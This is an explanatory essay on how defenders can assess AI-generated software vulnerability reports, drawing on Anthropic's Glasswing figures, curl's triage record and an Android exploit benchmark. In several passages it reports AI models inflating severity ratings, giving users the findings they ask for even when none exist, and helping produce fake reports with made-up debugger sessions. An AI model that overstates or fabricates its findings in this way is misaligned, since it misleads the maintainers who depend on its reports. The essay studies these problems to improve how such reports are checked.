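# Can defenders rely on AI-found software vulnerabilities they cannot check themselves?

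## What an AI vulnerability report claims and what it takes to check it

A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone do what the software's security rules forbid, such as reading another person's files or taking over a machine. For decades people searched for vulnerabilities by reading code or using tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and record the crashes. Large language models can now read source code, suggest what may be wrong with it and test those suggestions, and they produce reports faster than people can review them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the bottleneck is people's capacity to triage, report and patch vulnerabilities.

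Many of the people who have to act on these reports cannot check them, either because they have no security training or because they are trained but receive more reports than they can get through. Whether they can still defend their software depends on what exactly a report claims and whether someone can test that claim without understanding the code.

### An invented example

Suppose a program opens address books. Each entry in the file begins with a length field, which gives the number of bytes in the name that follows. The programmer reserved 64 bytes of memory for the name and wrote code that copies as many bytes as the length field specifies, without first comparing that number with 64. Programmers say that such code trusts its input. Ordinary files cause no trouble, but an entry with 5,000 in its length field makes the program write far past the end of the reserved memory, over whatever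 is stored next to it. The program may simply crash, or the person who made the file may be able to make it run their own instructions.

Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of AI-found vulnerabilities includes two flaws much like this one in real software. In the office suite LibreOffice, a key-length field in an encrypted PDF causes the program to write outside the memory reserved for the key. In the messaging library rabbitmq-c, a calculation using a message's length drops below zero, and the program reads far beyond the memory it should.

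Suppose an AI model reads the address-book code and reports the missing comparison. That claim is a finding, whether or not anyone has checked it. If an earlier function rejects every entry longer than 64 bytes, the finding is a false positive. If the flaw is real and the model doesn't report it, that is a miss. A small file that crashes the program is a proof of concept, and an added line that rejects numbers above 64 is a patch.

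Whether the bug counts as a vulnerability depends on the project's threat model, its statement of which attackers and misuses it defends against. A stranger can set the length field if people open address books that arrive by e-mail, but not if the program only opens files it wrote itself. Similarly, CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, says that if a program already requires administrator rights, its ability to do what administrators do is not a vulnerability. In *Documentation*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel's instructions for reporters, Willy Tarreau (2026) wrote that automated tools had increased the number of security reports, although most should have been treated as ordinary bugs. The kernel developers now explain the distinction on a separate page of the documentation, *The Linux Kernel threat model*.

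Severity, a rating of possible harm that usually runs from low to critical, also depends on circumstances. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, warn that models inflate these ratings. They add that outsiders cannot rate a risk properly because they do not know how a given organization has set up the software or what data is stored alongside it.

### From first suspicion to release

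*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which an AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and act on the results, does the early steps. The agent maps the program, noting where outside data comes in. It chooses which kinds of flaw to look for and where in the code to look, then writes down hypotheses, such as "the name copy may overrun". It tests each one by running an input against the program or by passing the hypothesis to another agent, and it drops or reworks those that fail. People usually take over with the hypotheses that survive.

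A bug in the Firefox browser shows who does what after an AI reports a finding. In early 2026, after twenty minutes examining the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, Claude Opus 4.6 reported a place where the browser keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers reproduced the bug on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox, and two colleagues confirmed it. The team then sent a report to Mozilla, the maintainer responsible for Firefox and for deciding what gets fixed in it, with a patch that Claude had written and the team had validated. Mozilla triaged the report, which meant checking the finding, judging how serious it was and deciding what to do. Most of the fixes from Anthropic's collaboration with Mozilla reached users in Firefox 148.

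By the time the researchers had submitted that one bug, Claude had produced fifty more crashing inputs. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each one, which moved much of the sorting from the finder to the maintainer. Anthropic sent 112 reports in all, and the effort yielded 22 vulnerabilities.

Other arrangements put the sorting elsewhere. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to reproduce findings, rate them and write the reports. But 3,225 of the 5,087 findings it had reported by November 2, 2026 went to maintainers without that check, some at the maintainers' request. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

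Under CNCF's rule, once a maintainer accepts a finding, the person who owns the code is responsible for the fix and should first receive a clear explanation, a proof of concept and a severity rating. Several parties may have rated the severity by then. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) keeps separate entries for the ratings by Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer. After the maintainer releases a patch, everyone who runs the software still has to install it themselves.

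Maintainers have limited time to check a report. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer has 90 days before the company makes a finding public. For findings reported from January 1, 2027, the limit drops to 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 days for the rest, with short extensions for maintainers who are making progress.

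### Why a defender may be unable to check

The most common reason defenders cannot check a report is now lack of time. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that reviewing one report takes one to eight hours. Robinson, the technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, put it at two to eight hours in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). He also estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once. At Robinson's rate, two hundred reports would take one person ten to forty working weeks.

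Good vulnerability reports take longer to assess than bad ones, Daniel Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. He is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In his experience, each report takes hours to days to assess, and the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the problem. He also quotes a calculation by the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them would cost $128,000 if an engineer spent half an hour on each.

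Defenders who cannot check these reports themselves are often experts. Stenberg names 28 overloaded projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel. According to a proposed addition to the kernel's *Documentation*, overload sometimes forces maintainers to ignore AI-assisted reports of poor quality or accuracy. Reports of invented vulnerabilities are particularly damaging because, as *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) points out, they arrive through the channel that gets attention first and use up the scarce time for security work.

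Lack of security expertise is also common, though it seems to have been measured less well. A person can write an excellent image library without learning how attackers think. Before the present wave, *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024), based on a survey of 80 maintainers and interviews with 22, found that lack of awareness was one barrier to adopting their hosting platform's security features. Today the reporter may know no more than the recipient. Robinson told Axios that many people who submit findings cannot answer maintainers' follow-up questions. According to CNCF, it is now trivial for non-experts to find real vulnerabilities or to produce convincing reports of unreal ones. A report's wording gives little help in telling which kind it describes. Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's security chief, told CyberScoop that AI tools tend to give users what they ask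 for even when it is not there, and that the resulting reports are full of speculation and qualifiers that a human has to follow up.

Some defenders have the skill and time to check a finding but lack access to the code or the equipment for a test. A hospital that runs a closed-source product, for example, cannot read its code. Outsiders to a disclosure program may not even see the details of a finding. Until the disclosure window closes, Anthropic's public ledger shows each finding only as a hash, a string of characters computed from its details. Anyone can later confirm that the published details match the hash, but the hash does not show whether the finding is true. The details are withheld for good reason, since they would also help attackers, but this leaves readers with little evidence. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that the company was in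 effect asking readers to trust it about its program for finding and fixing flaws. Missing equipment can also prevent a check. TechSpot reported that the kernel developer Andrew Lunn proposed deleting more than 27,000 lines of Linux drivers for old network cards after AI tools and fuzzing turned up theoretical faults in them. Lunn saw little sense in fixing drivers that might have no users, but would restore one if somebody still owned the card and would maintain the code.

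The remaining findings, those whose reasoning is too hard for any available human to follow, still look rare. The nearest published case may be a Linux networking bug that Bajaj and colleagues found with AI help. It appears only when two parts of the kernel, running at the same time, access the same list in the wrong order. The bug lasted from January 2022 to March 2026 despite constant fuzzing and several rounds of review. The kernel has over 30 million lines of code and few experts who review timing problems. The agent worked out the cause from the crash report in several hours. Although the bug was hard to find, the finding is not hard to check, because the fix changes one line and a kernel developer can follow the published explanation without much trouble. Research on scalable oversight, the study of how a less capable judge can supervise a more capable AI system, is largely preparation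 for when people can no longer follow the explanations.

### What an AI auditor can assert

The claim that a flaw exists is the easiest to support, because one example provides most of the evidence needed. If the address-book program crashes on the supplied file, the overrun is real, and nobody has to examine the rest of the program. The crash does not show whether the bug breaks a rule in the threat model. Stenberg finds that AI tools are great at spotting bugs but still weak at understanding security context, and that they produce reports that are technically correct but wrong about security.

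"This code has no flaws" is a claim about every possible input. A tester could try all 65,536 values of a two-byte length field, but the 64-byte name that follows it can take about 10<sup>154</sup> values, which is too many to try. Accepting a clean result therefore means relying on an argument about the code or trusting whoever examined it. If they missed a flaw, there is no crash or report to examine.

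Rerunning the proof of concept only partly checks the claim that a patch works, because it shows only whether the patch stops that one file. If the file contains a 5,000-byte entry, a patch that rejects only entries of exactly that length would pass the test but still let 4,999-byte entries through. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, David Wheeler says a fix must remove the whole vulnerability, add no new one and leave the software's functions intact. Each requirement covers many inputs, so calling even a one-line patch correct means claiming that none of those inputs exposes a flaw. Anthropic's researchers automatically checked whether the original bug could still occur and whether existing tests still passed, but they do not guarantee that a patch that passes both checks is fit to merge.

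### The pessimistic argument

There is a simple argument that people who cannot check findings are in a hopeless position.

1. Defenders need AI audits, because attackers can run them too.
2. Someone who cannot check a finding can only take the model's word or refuse it.
3. Taking its word lets errors through, and refusing it leaves real holes open.
4. So such people cannot defend their software dependably.

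The need for AI audits is hard to dispute. Filippo Valsorda, a former head of security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers and attackers can now run models about as good as almost any security researcher, though open models take a few months to catch up. In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Greg Kroah-Hartman writes that the usual cycle of disclosure and patching was built for slower attackers.

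The dilemma in the third premise holds for any auditor that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A defender who accepts a false positive wastes time and changes working code needlessly, while one who accepts a false "no flaws" stops looking for flaws that are still there. A more accurate auditor would make these errors less often, but a defender who cannot check its findings still could not tell which ones are wrong.

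The argument depends on the second premise, which is much less secure. It assumes that understanding is the only way to check. Somebody who has never written a program can open the suspicious address book on a spare machine, watch the program crash, install the patch and open the file again. That person has checked something without simply believing the model or refusing to believe it. The premise also overlooks that people have different reasons for not checking. An expert with no time needs a quicker check, while a novice needs one that works without expertise.

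Mozilla's experience partly supports the more hopeful reading. The Firefox team told Anthropic that it could trust the reports because they came with small test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches. But Mozilla employs people who can read the code when the evidence looks odd, so its example shows that evidence saves experts time, but not how much it would help someone without those experts. The evidence can also be faulty, particularly when a model made it. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of the AI-generated reproducers, the steps or programs meant to make a bug happen again, compared with 5.14% of the others.

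## What counts as a correct finding, and how often AI findings are correct

By November 2, 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by Anthropic's models and judged 94.2% of them valid. That same month, curl's maintainers reviewed 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them and accepted five, or 11%. Both figures can be right because the firms counted every real bug, even those that maintainers would probably never fix, whereas curl's maintainers counted only the bugs they regard as security problems.

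### Four meanings of "correct"

In the weakest sense, a finding is correct if the program does what the report describes, as the address-book program in the earlier example does when it writes past the end of its reserved memory. Such a finding may still not describe a vulnerability under the project's threat model. Even when the vulnerability is real, its severity rating can be wrong. Maintainers also decide whether a problem is worth fixing, and they often fix harmless bugs and sometimes leave real vulnerabilities unfixed.

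The 45 curl findings came from OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source software with several Claude models (Gooding, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, 2026). One of the models is Mythos, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding flaws. Anthropic's e-mail to curl rated one finding medium and 44 low. The maintainers' verdicts, reported in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), give very different results depending on what counts as correct.

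| Question about the finding | Yes, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Does it identify a real problem in the code? | 41 |
| Is the problem a vulnerability by curl's standards? | 5 |
| Is it a vulnerability of the severity Anthropic gave? | 4 |
| Had the maintainers dealt with it when Stenberg wrote? | about 30 |

Most of the gap comes from 36 findings that the maintainers class as "just a bug". Three more described no actual problem. Following the advice in one would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. One could therefore fairly say that the scanner was right 91%, 11% or 9% of the time.

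A real bug is not always a vulnerability. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives examples of problems that the project does not count as vulnerabilities. Stenberg explains the project's labels for assessed reports in *Scrutinize our assessments*. He complains that AI models now try strange sequences of calls and combinations of options until something unexpected happens. Real applications are unlikely to use those combinations. In other cases, the failure happens every time, so any programmer whose application triggered it would notice at once.

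Severity depends even more on facts outside the code. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) describes a flaw in Temporal Server, a system for running business processes, that Mythos rated critical. The maintainers rated it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Mythos also rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers settled on medium. An attacker would first need the master credential for the whole cluster and could then only read data.

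Maintainers may also decline to fix a real bug. Anthropic's "won't fix" category includes bugs outside a project's threat model and bugs in code that normally cannot be reached. Other findings are correct but reported late. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Even an expert's verdict can change within a day. In *Daniel's week* of April 18, 2026, Stenberg recalls confirming a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then deciding it was just a bug. The curl team has also been raising its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities and now dismisses issues it would once have accepted, so the share of AI reports it confirms could fall even if the models don't get worse.

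### Anthropic's 94.2%

The 94.2% comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. The company and about 50 partners use Mythos to look for flaws in important software, and Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Its public dashboard covers the open-source work. Help Net Security reported the May figures below, and the November figures come from the dashboard.

| Findings in open-source projects | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
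|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The 37,966 candidates are all the distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produced, before anyone sorted them. Most of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without a firm's review, so the rows do not form a single sequence. Of the 6,009 findings that the firms judged valid, only 1,862 had reached a maintainer by November.

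The 94.2% measures precision, the share of findings that are real, but Anthropic counts as real even bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. This is sensible because the firms give their verdict before the maintainer has seen the report, so they cannot know what the maintainer will decide. But it means that the rate mostly measures whether the bugs exist. The rate could be much lower if maintainers judged the same findings as curl's team does. Anthropic also warns that a firm may occasionally accept a false finding or reject a true one.

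The company considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the findings they had received. The other 88% may still be correct, because many reports were recent and many maintainers were overloaded. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. A patch also does not prove that a bug was a vulnerability, since maintainers fix ordinary bugs too, such as the 36 at curl.

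Partners who scan their own code know more about how they use it, which helps them judge findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos. These results are encouraging, but they do not include a count of the findings that turned out to be wrong.

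### The findings that no firm has reviewed

In November the firms had still not reviewed 31,590 candidates, 83% of the total. From the counts alone, the valid share of all candidates could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed one is false, to 99%, if every one is real. Any estimate in between depends on how closely the unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones.

In May, the findings that people had reviewed did not closely resemble the full set of candidates. Mythos had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates (27%) high or critical, but this group supplied 1,752 of the roughly 1,900 reviewed findings (about 92%), because Anthropic was deliberately prioritizing the most serious ones. Echo, the software supply-chain company that compiled the figures for Help Net Security, warned that the 90.8% might reflect little more than the quality of the best candidates.

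This could skew the result in either direction. Lower-rated findings may be less reliable if a model calls a bug critical only when the evidence is stronger, or more reliable because a modest claim is easier to get right. Subtracting the high and critical findings from the May totals leaves about 148 lower-rated findings, of which the reviewers accepted 139, or 94%. This group is small, and the reviewers may have chosen it for its promising evidence, but it gives no sign that lower-rated findings are mostly false.

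The later reviews are also mildly reassuring. Between May and November, the firms reviewed about 4,500 more findings and accepted roughly 96% of them. The acceptance rate would probably have fallen if the firms had been working down a fixed list from the best candidate to the worst. However, Claude added nearly 15,000 new candidates in that period, so the firms may never have had to go far down the list.

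The batch that curl received suggests how a strict maintainer might judge the rest. Nearly all of it had a low rating, and 91% of the findings were real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The firms' rate may therefore carry over fairly well as an estimate of how many bugs are real, but badly as an estimate of how many are vulnerabilities. This evidence comes from only one project, though.

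Reviewing a random sample would give a better answer with modest effort. If the firms picked 400 of the unreviewed candidates at random and reviewed them in the usual way, the share they accepted would very probably be within five percentage points of the share they would accept if they reviewed all 31,590. The firms have already done about sixteen times as many reviews as this sample would need. They could also ask maintainers to judge the same sample, which would show how many of the bugs are real and how many are vulnerabilities.

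In May, Anthropic made a more limited extrapolation of its own. Of the 1,752 reviewed findings that Mythos had rated high or critical, 1,587 (90.6%) were valid, and reviewers agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Applying the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings with those ratings gives nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This is more defensible than applying the 90.8% to every candidate, because it compares findings with the same initial rating, but it still assumes that the reviewers had not started with the most convincing ones.

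### Inflated severity and the dispute over the counts

The May figures also imply that 493 findings, almost a third of those that survived review, were real but less serious than Mythos had rated them. Maintainers seem stricter than the reviewing firms. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck looked at the findings on Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

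VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to deal with first, so it benefits if people distrust the severity ratings that come with AI findings. Garrity's article ends with an invitation to try VulnCheck's products. But the ratings he compared are public, and other evidence supports the same conclusion. Among 27 published findings that Help Net Security discusses, Mythos had rated eight critical, and only one kept that rating. Mythos had overstated the severity of 13 and understated one. Garrity (2026) notes in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic itself had acknowledged that Claude's ratings were higher than those of outside reviewers.

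The gap may be wider than Garrity measured. Maintainers usually record a severity by publishing a security advisory, so findings they dismiss tend to have no maintainer rating and drop out of the comparison. Garrity suspects that Claude rated the findings from a generic prompt, without much guidance from a specialist. He also objects that the ledger omits the details behind each score, such as what access an attacker would need. Without them, an outsider can see that two ratings differ but not which assumption caused the difference.

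Errors in severity ratings mostly overstate the problem. Stenberg says it is basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem reported to curl. A defender who cannot assess severity therefore has more reason to doubt a critical rating than a low one, though a single understated flaw could still do serious harm.

Garrity also complains that Anthropic's numbers are inconsistent. In September the dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while the ledger marked 202 as fixed. The main ledger had 82 CVE identifiers, which are entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, but the separate list of CVEs had only 70. Garrity wondered whether an AI had helped maintain the ledger with too little human review. By November the gap in fixes had grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 on the ledger, against the dashboard's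 629.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered VulnCheck directly. The closest it came was a note about the November update explaining why three of its totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, had fallen since October. Anthropic had stopped counting many reported findings that turned out to duplicate its other findings, as well as some it had withdrawn.

This explains part of the mismatch. VulnCheck counted roughly 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among the ledger's 7,349 entries. Removing them leaves about 5,280, close to the 5,087 that Anthropic says it has reported, and the ledger also includes some findings that Anthropic has not yet reported. The difference in the number of fixes remains unexplained. It is also unclear from the note whether the duplicates still count toward the 94.2%, a question VulnCheck raised when the rate rose from 90.8%.

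Some of VulnCheck's comparisons are weaker than they look. Garrity pointed out in September that the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones, and took this as a reason to doubt the rate of valid findings. But a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily false, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to its details produces a new one, and a duplicate can still describe a real bug. Garrity also divided the fixes by all the candidates and got 0.8%, but this groups false findings with those that nobody has had time to examine. The figure reflects the shortage of reviewers more than how often Claude is wrong. Still, if several findings describe the same bug, a count of valid findings exaggerates the number of flaws in the software, and a maintainer may have to read about the same bug more than once.

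### How the reports to curl changed

The curl project publishes rejected reports as well as confirmed ones, so its record shows how AI findings have changed over time. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that his posts gradually shifted from complaining about stupid AI reports to describing "high quality chaos", which began for curl around March 2026.

Curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019 and eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years more than 15% of the submissions were real, but in 2025 the share dropped below 5%. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one of Stenberg's favorite examples from that year. Someone claimed to have found a new kind of attack on curl's code for HTTP/3, a protocol that browsers use to load web pages. The report included a proof of concept, a description of the test setup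 and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. It looked credible, but the supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg says he wasted far too much time on it.

The false report had all the parts of a good one, including what looked like a record of someone testing the program. Even a careful reader could not have relied on that record until somebody repeated the test.

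Stenberg thought the money was attracting such reports. Curl paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, which in his view explained why reporters called every flaw critical. The team asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could return under a new name, and public shaming helped only a little. Curl ended the payments on January 31, 2026. According to HackerOne, the platform that handled curl's reports, other programs, such as Ruby's and Node's, had seen no comparable increase.

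For a month curl took reports through GitHub, and on March 1 it returned to HackerOne. From then on the reports were much better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, about the same as before the bad reports began, even though reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all the reporters now used AI. The payments ended and the models improved within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the better reports.

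The share of reports that were confirmed had recovered, but the others were failing for different reasons. Many of the failed reports in 2025 were made up. During most of 2026, about 43% of reports described a real bug that wasn't a vulnerability, and by the fall Stenberg considered made-up reports practically gone. Fixing these bugs improves curl, but the reports are harder on the maintainers, who can't reject them just by noticing that a named function doesn't exist. In May the maintainers were getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending most of his time on them.

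That month curl also received the results of its first Mythos scan, which somebody with access to the model had run for the project. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", but Stenberg (2026) notes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the AI itself had confirmed them. Several AI agents had read the files in parallel, and the main session had then rechecked the source code for each suspected flaw. After several hours, curl's security team had reduced the five to one low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was just a bug.

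But the same scan also listed about twenty bugs that Mythos had not classed as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model was good at reading curl's code but much worse at judging what curl's developers promise users. Re-reading the code would not have corrected this, because those promises were in the documentation.

In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues. One was being treated as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg wrote about the work in *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026. The confirmed share was one in five for Mythos, one in 22 for the Trail of Bits scan and five in 45 for OSS Scanner, compared with around one in six for ordinary reports. These shares show how far a figure like 94.2% may be from what a maintainer experiences. The numbers are too small to rank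 the tools, and the standard has also shifted.

Curl is probably a hard case, however. People have tested it for decades, and other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred bug fixes before Mythos arrived. The share of findings that are correct depends partly on how many flaws are left to find. An auditor might examine 1,000 suspicious places in a program, recognize 90% of the real vulnerabilities and wrongly report 2% of the harmless places. If 100 of the places are vulnerable, it reports 90 real flaws and 18 false ones, so 83% of its findings are correct. If only 10 are vulnerable, it reports 9 real flaws and about 20 false ones, so only 31% are correct. A neglected program might therefore get a higher share of correct findings than curl does, and that share should fall as its maintainers fix what the auditor finds.

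Reports can still be useful when only a small share of their findings are confirmed. On September 15 a researcher at Anthropic, using OSS Scanner, reported a flaw in curl that could in rare circumstances let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. Stenberg calls it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, and the team rated it high severity. In May he had written that curl's last high-severity flaw dated from October 2023. The team confirmed the new flaw within hours and shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six to release the fix sooner. A project that ignored the scanner because most of its findings are trivial would have missed this one. By November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, more than the roughly 50 Stenberg had predicted in April.

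Stenberg is undecided about whether the scanner is worth the work. After the batch of 45, he concluded that the reports were high quality but classified far too many issues as vulnerabilities, and that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

### Filtering findings before they reach maintainers

If most raw findings are duplicates, ordinary bugs or exaggerations, someone other than the maintainer could remove them first. GitHub and Microsoft tried this in the pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, which ended with 99 reports. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the process. A Microsoft security model scanned the code of six projects, including the web framework Express and the image software ImageMagick. GitHub's security team then removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers checked the remaining findings by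 hand, spending about two days on each project. They worked out a fix for each problem before contacting the maintainers privately.

By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release. That share is far higher than the 12% of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had patched, but the two programs are hard to compare. Anthropic had written to 680 projects, many of which may have nobody available to respond. The pilot's six projects all came from a GitHub program that funds open-source security, and their maintainers received proposed fixes that a person had already checked. One ImageMagick maintainer said that it used to take half an hour to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient.

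The pilot suggests that people who cannot check raw AI findings may do better with a small number that someone else has checked. But the checking took seven specialists, and most projects lack that labor. Filtering can also remove real vulnerabilities. If the researchers wrongly discarded one, it is still in the software and its maintainers have no report of it.

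## Evidence that can be run without understanding the code

Projects without security specialists need a way to check findings without understanding the code. This may be possible, contrary to the pessimistic argument, because a claim can be hard to discover but easy to confirm. Guessing the combination of a four-digit lock can take up to 10,000 attempts. But if a stranger says the combination is 4071, the owner can check it in one attempt, without knowing how the stranger got the number or whether the stranger is honest.

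Many software flaws tend to be hard to find but easy for a programmer to confirm. Bajaj and colleagues describe one in the core of Apple's operating systems, where a programmer had written a size check the wrong way round. The flaw reached users in September 2023, and Apple fixed it in March 2026. Random testing was unlikely to trigger it, but a programmer who looks at the right lines can see the mistake at once. Defenders who cannot read the code can't confirm a flaw this way, so they need a claim that a computer can test for them.

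### Running a proof of concept

Memory errors are the easiest to check. Suppose a model reports the missing comparison in the address-book program and supplies a small file with 5,000 in one length field. A defender could check the report in four steps.

1. Set up a virtual machine with no network connection and nothing valuable on it, in case the file is harmful.
2. Build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to the program's memory accesses and stops it when one falls outside the memory reserved for it.
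3. Open an ordinary address book, to make sure that the sanitizer stays quiet when nothing is wrong.
4. Open the supplied file. If the finding is correct, the sanitizer stops the program and reports an attempt to write past the end of a 64-byte block, along with the line of code responsible.

Without the sanitizer, the program might overwrite the neighboring memory and keep running without reporting an error. The sanitizer is also independent of the model, which chose the file but had no influence on how the sanitizer checks memory accesses. The defender, or someone the defender trusts, has to run the program, because a reporter can fake a record of a run, as in the invented HTTP/3 report to curl.

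Building the program with a sanitizer requires a programmer but not a security specialist, and should be routine for most maintainers of software prone to memory errors. A hospital using a closed-source product usually cannot do this and would have to watch for a visible crash instead.

Tests like this remove many mistakes before a report goes out. Bajaj and colleagues ran suspected flaws on a version of Apple's kernel with a built-in memory checker, and conclude that such testing can significantly reduce false positives. But a proof of concept is sometimes more than one small file. For one networking flaw, the AI agent had to write a program that acted as the second machine in a complex exchange of messages.

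### What a crash proves

The crash proves that the fault happens in this build (this version of the program, compiled with these options), but not that an attacker can cause it. The model's test program may call the name-copying function directly, skipping an earlier function that rejects long names. Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) add in *Antiproof* that a test may run with privileges no attacker would have, and that the operating system's protections may stop an attack that works in theory.

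The crash also doesn't show that the fault matters. Reading a single byte past the end of a block is a memory error, but an attacker may be unable to do anything with it. The program may also contain the same mistake elsewhere, such as in the code that copies telephone numbers. Running the proof of concept can therefore confirm only that a finding is "correct" in the weakest of the four senses. Many of curl's "just a bug" findings could have passed such a test.

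Some faults do not appear on every run. The first crash report for the Linux timing bug that Bajaj and colleagues found included no reliable way to reproduce the crash. If a timing bug shows up in one run out of 100, a defender who runs the test 50 times still has about a 60% chance of never seeing it.

### Flaws that cause no crash

A computer can detect some flaws only after someone has written down the rule they break. Home Assistant, a program for controlling locks, lights and other household devices, can unlock the front door when its owner's phone arrives home. Until the developers fixed it in 2026, its Android app accepted location updates from any other app on the phone, so a malicious app could falsely report that the phone was at home, and the door could open. A memory check would not detect this, because the code runs as written. The same is true of a missing permission check that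 lets one customer read another's invoices, or a shop that accepts a single-use discount code twice.

An automatic test for such a rule is called an oracle. The sanitizer is a ready-made oracle for memory errors, but someone has to write one for the front door. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls its oracles probes. Its Home Assistant probe reads the phone's recorded location from the server after an attack and triggers if the location has changed.

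The researchers wrote and reviewed 495 probes for 13 Android apps. For each app they listed what an attacker must not be able to do, worked out what trace a violation would leave, and wrote a check for that trace. Because a probe checks for a broken rule rather than for a particular flaw, it can catch flaws its author did not know about. For example, an agent discovered the Home Assistant flaw during the experiment, and the probe triggered.

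Five AI agents then had two hours per attempt to find a flaw and submit one exploit. The attacker either controlled another app on the victim's phone or had an ordinary account on the app's server. The researchers replayed each exploit against a fresh copy of the app and ran the probes, which they had hidden from the agents. The probes check only data that the attacker should not be able to fake, so an exploit cannot pass by printing a success message.

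Without source code, the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, triggered probes in seven of the 13 apps when working from the victim's phone, but in only two of 12 when working from an ordinary account. Across all agents and both settings, the trigger rate was 28.8% without source code and 32.8% with it.

The type of probe mattered more. Of the 495 probes, 81 test general rules, such as that the app must not crash or leak a planted secret. They ran during 80 successful attacks from the victim's phone and caught none. Only the probes for a particular app triggered, so a defender watching for crashes would have thought all 80 attacks had failed. Programmers mostly write Android apps in languages that prevent memory errors, though, so general probes would probably catch more in a program such as Firefox.

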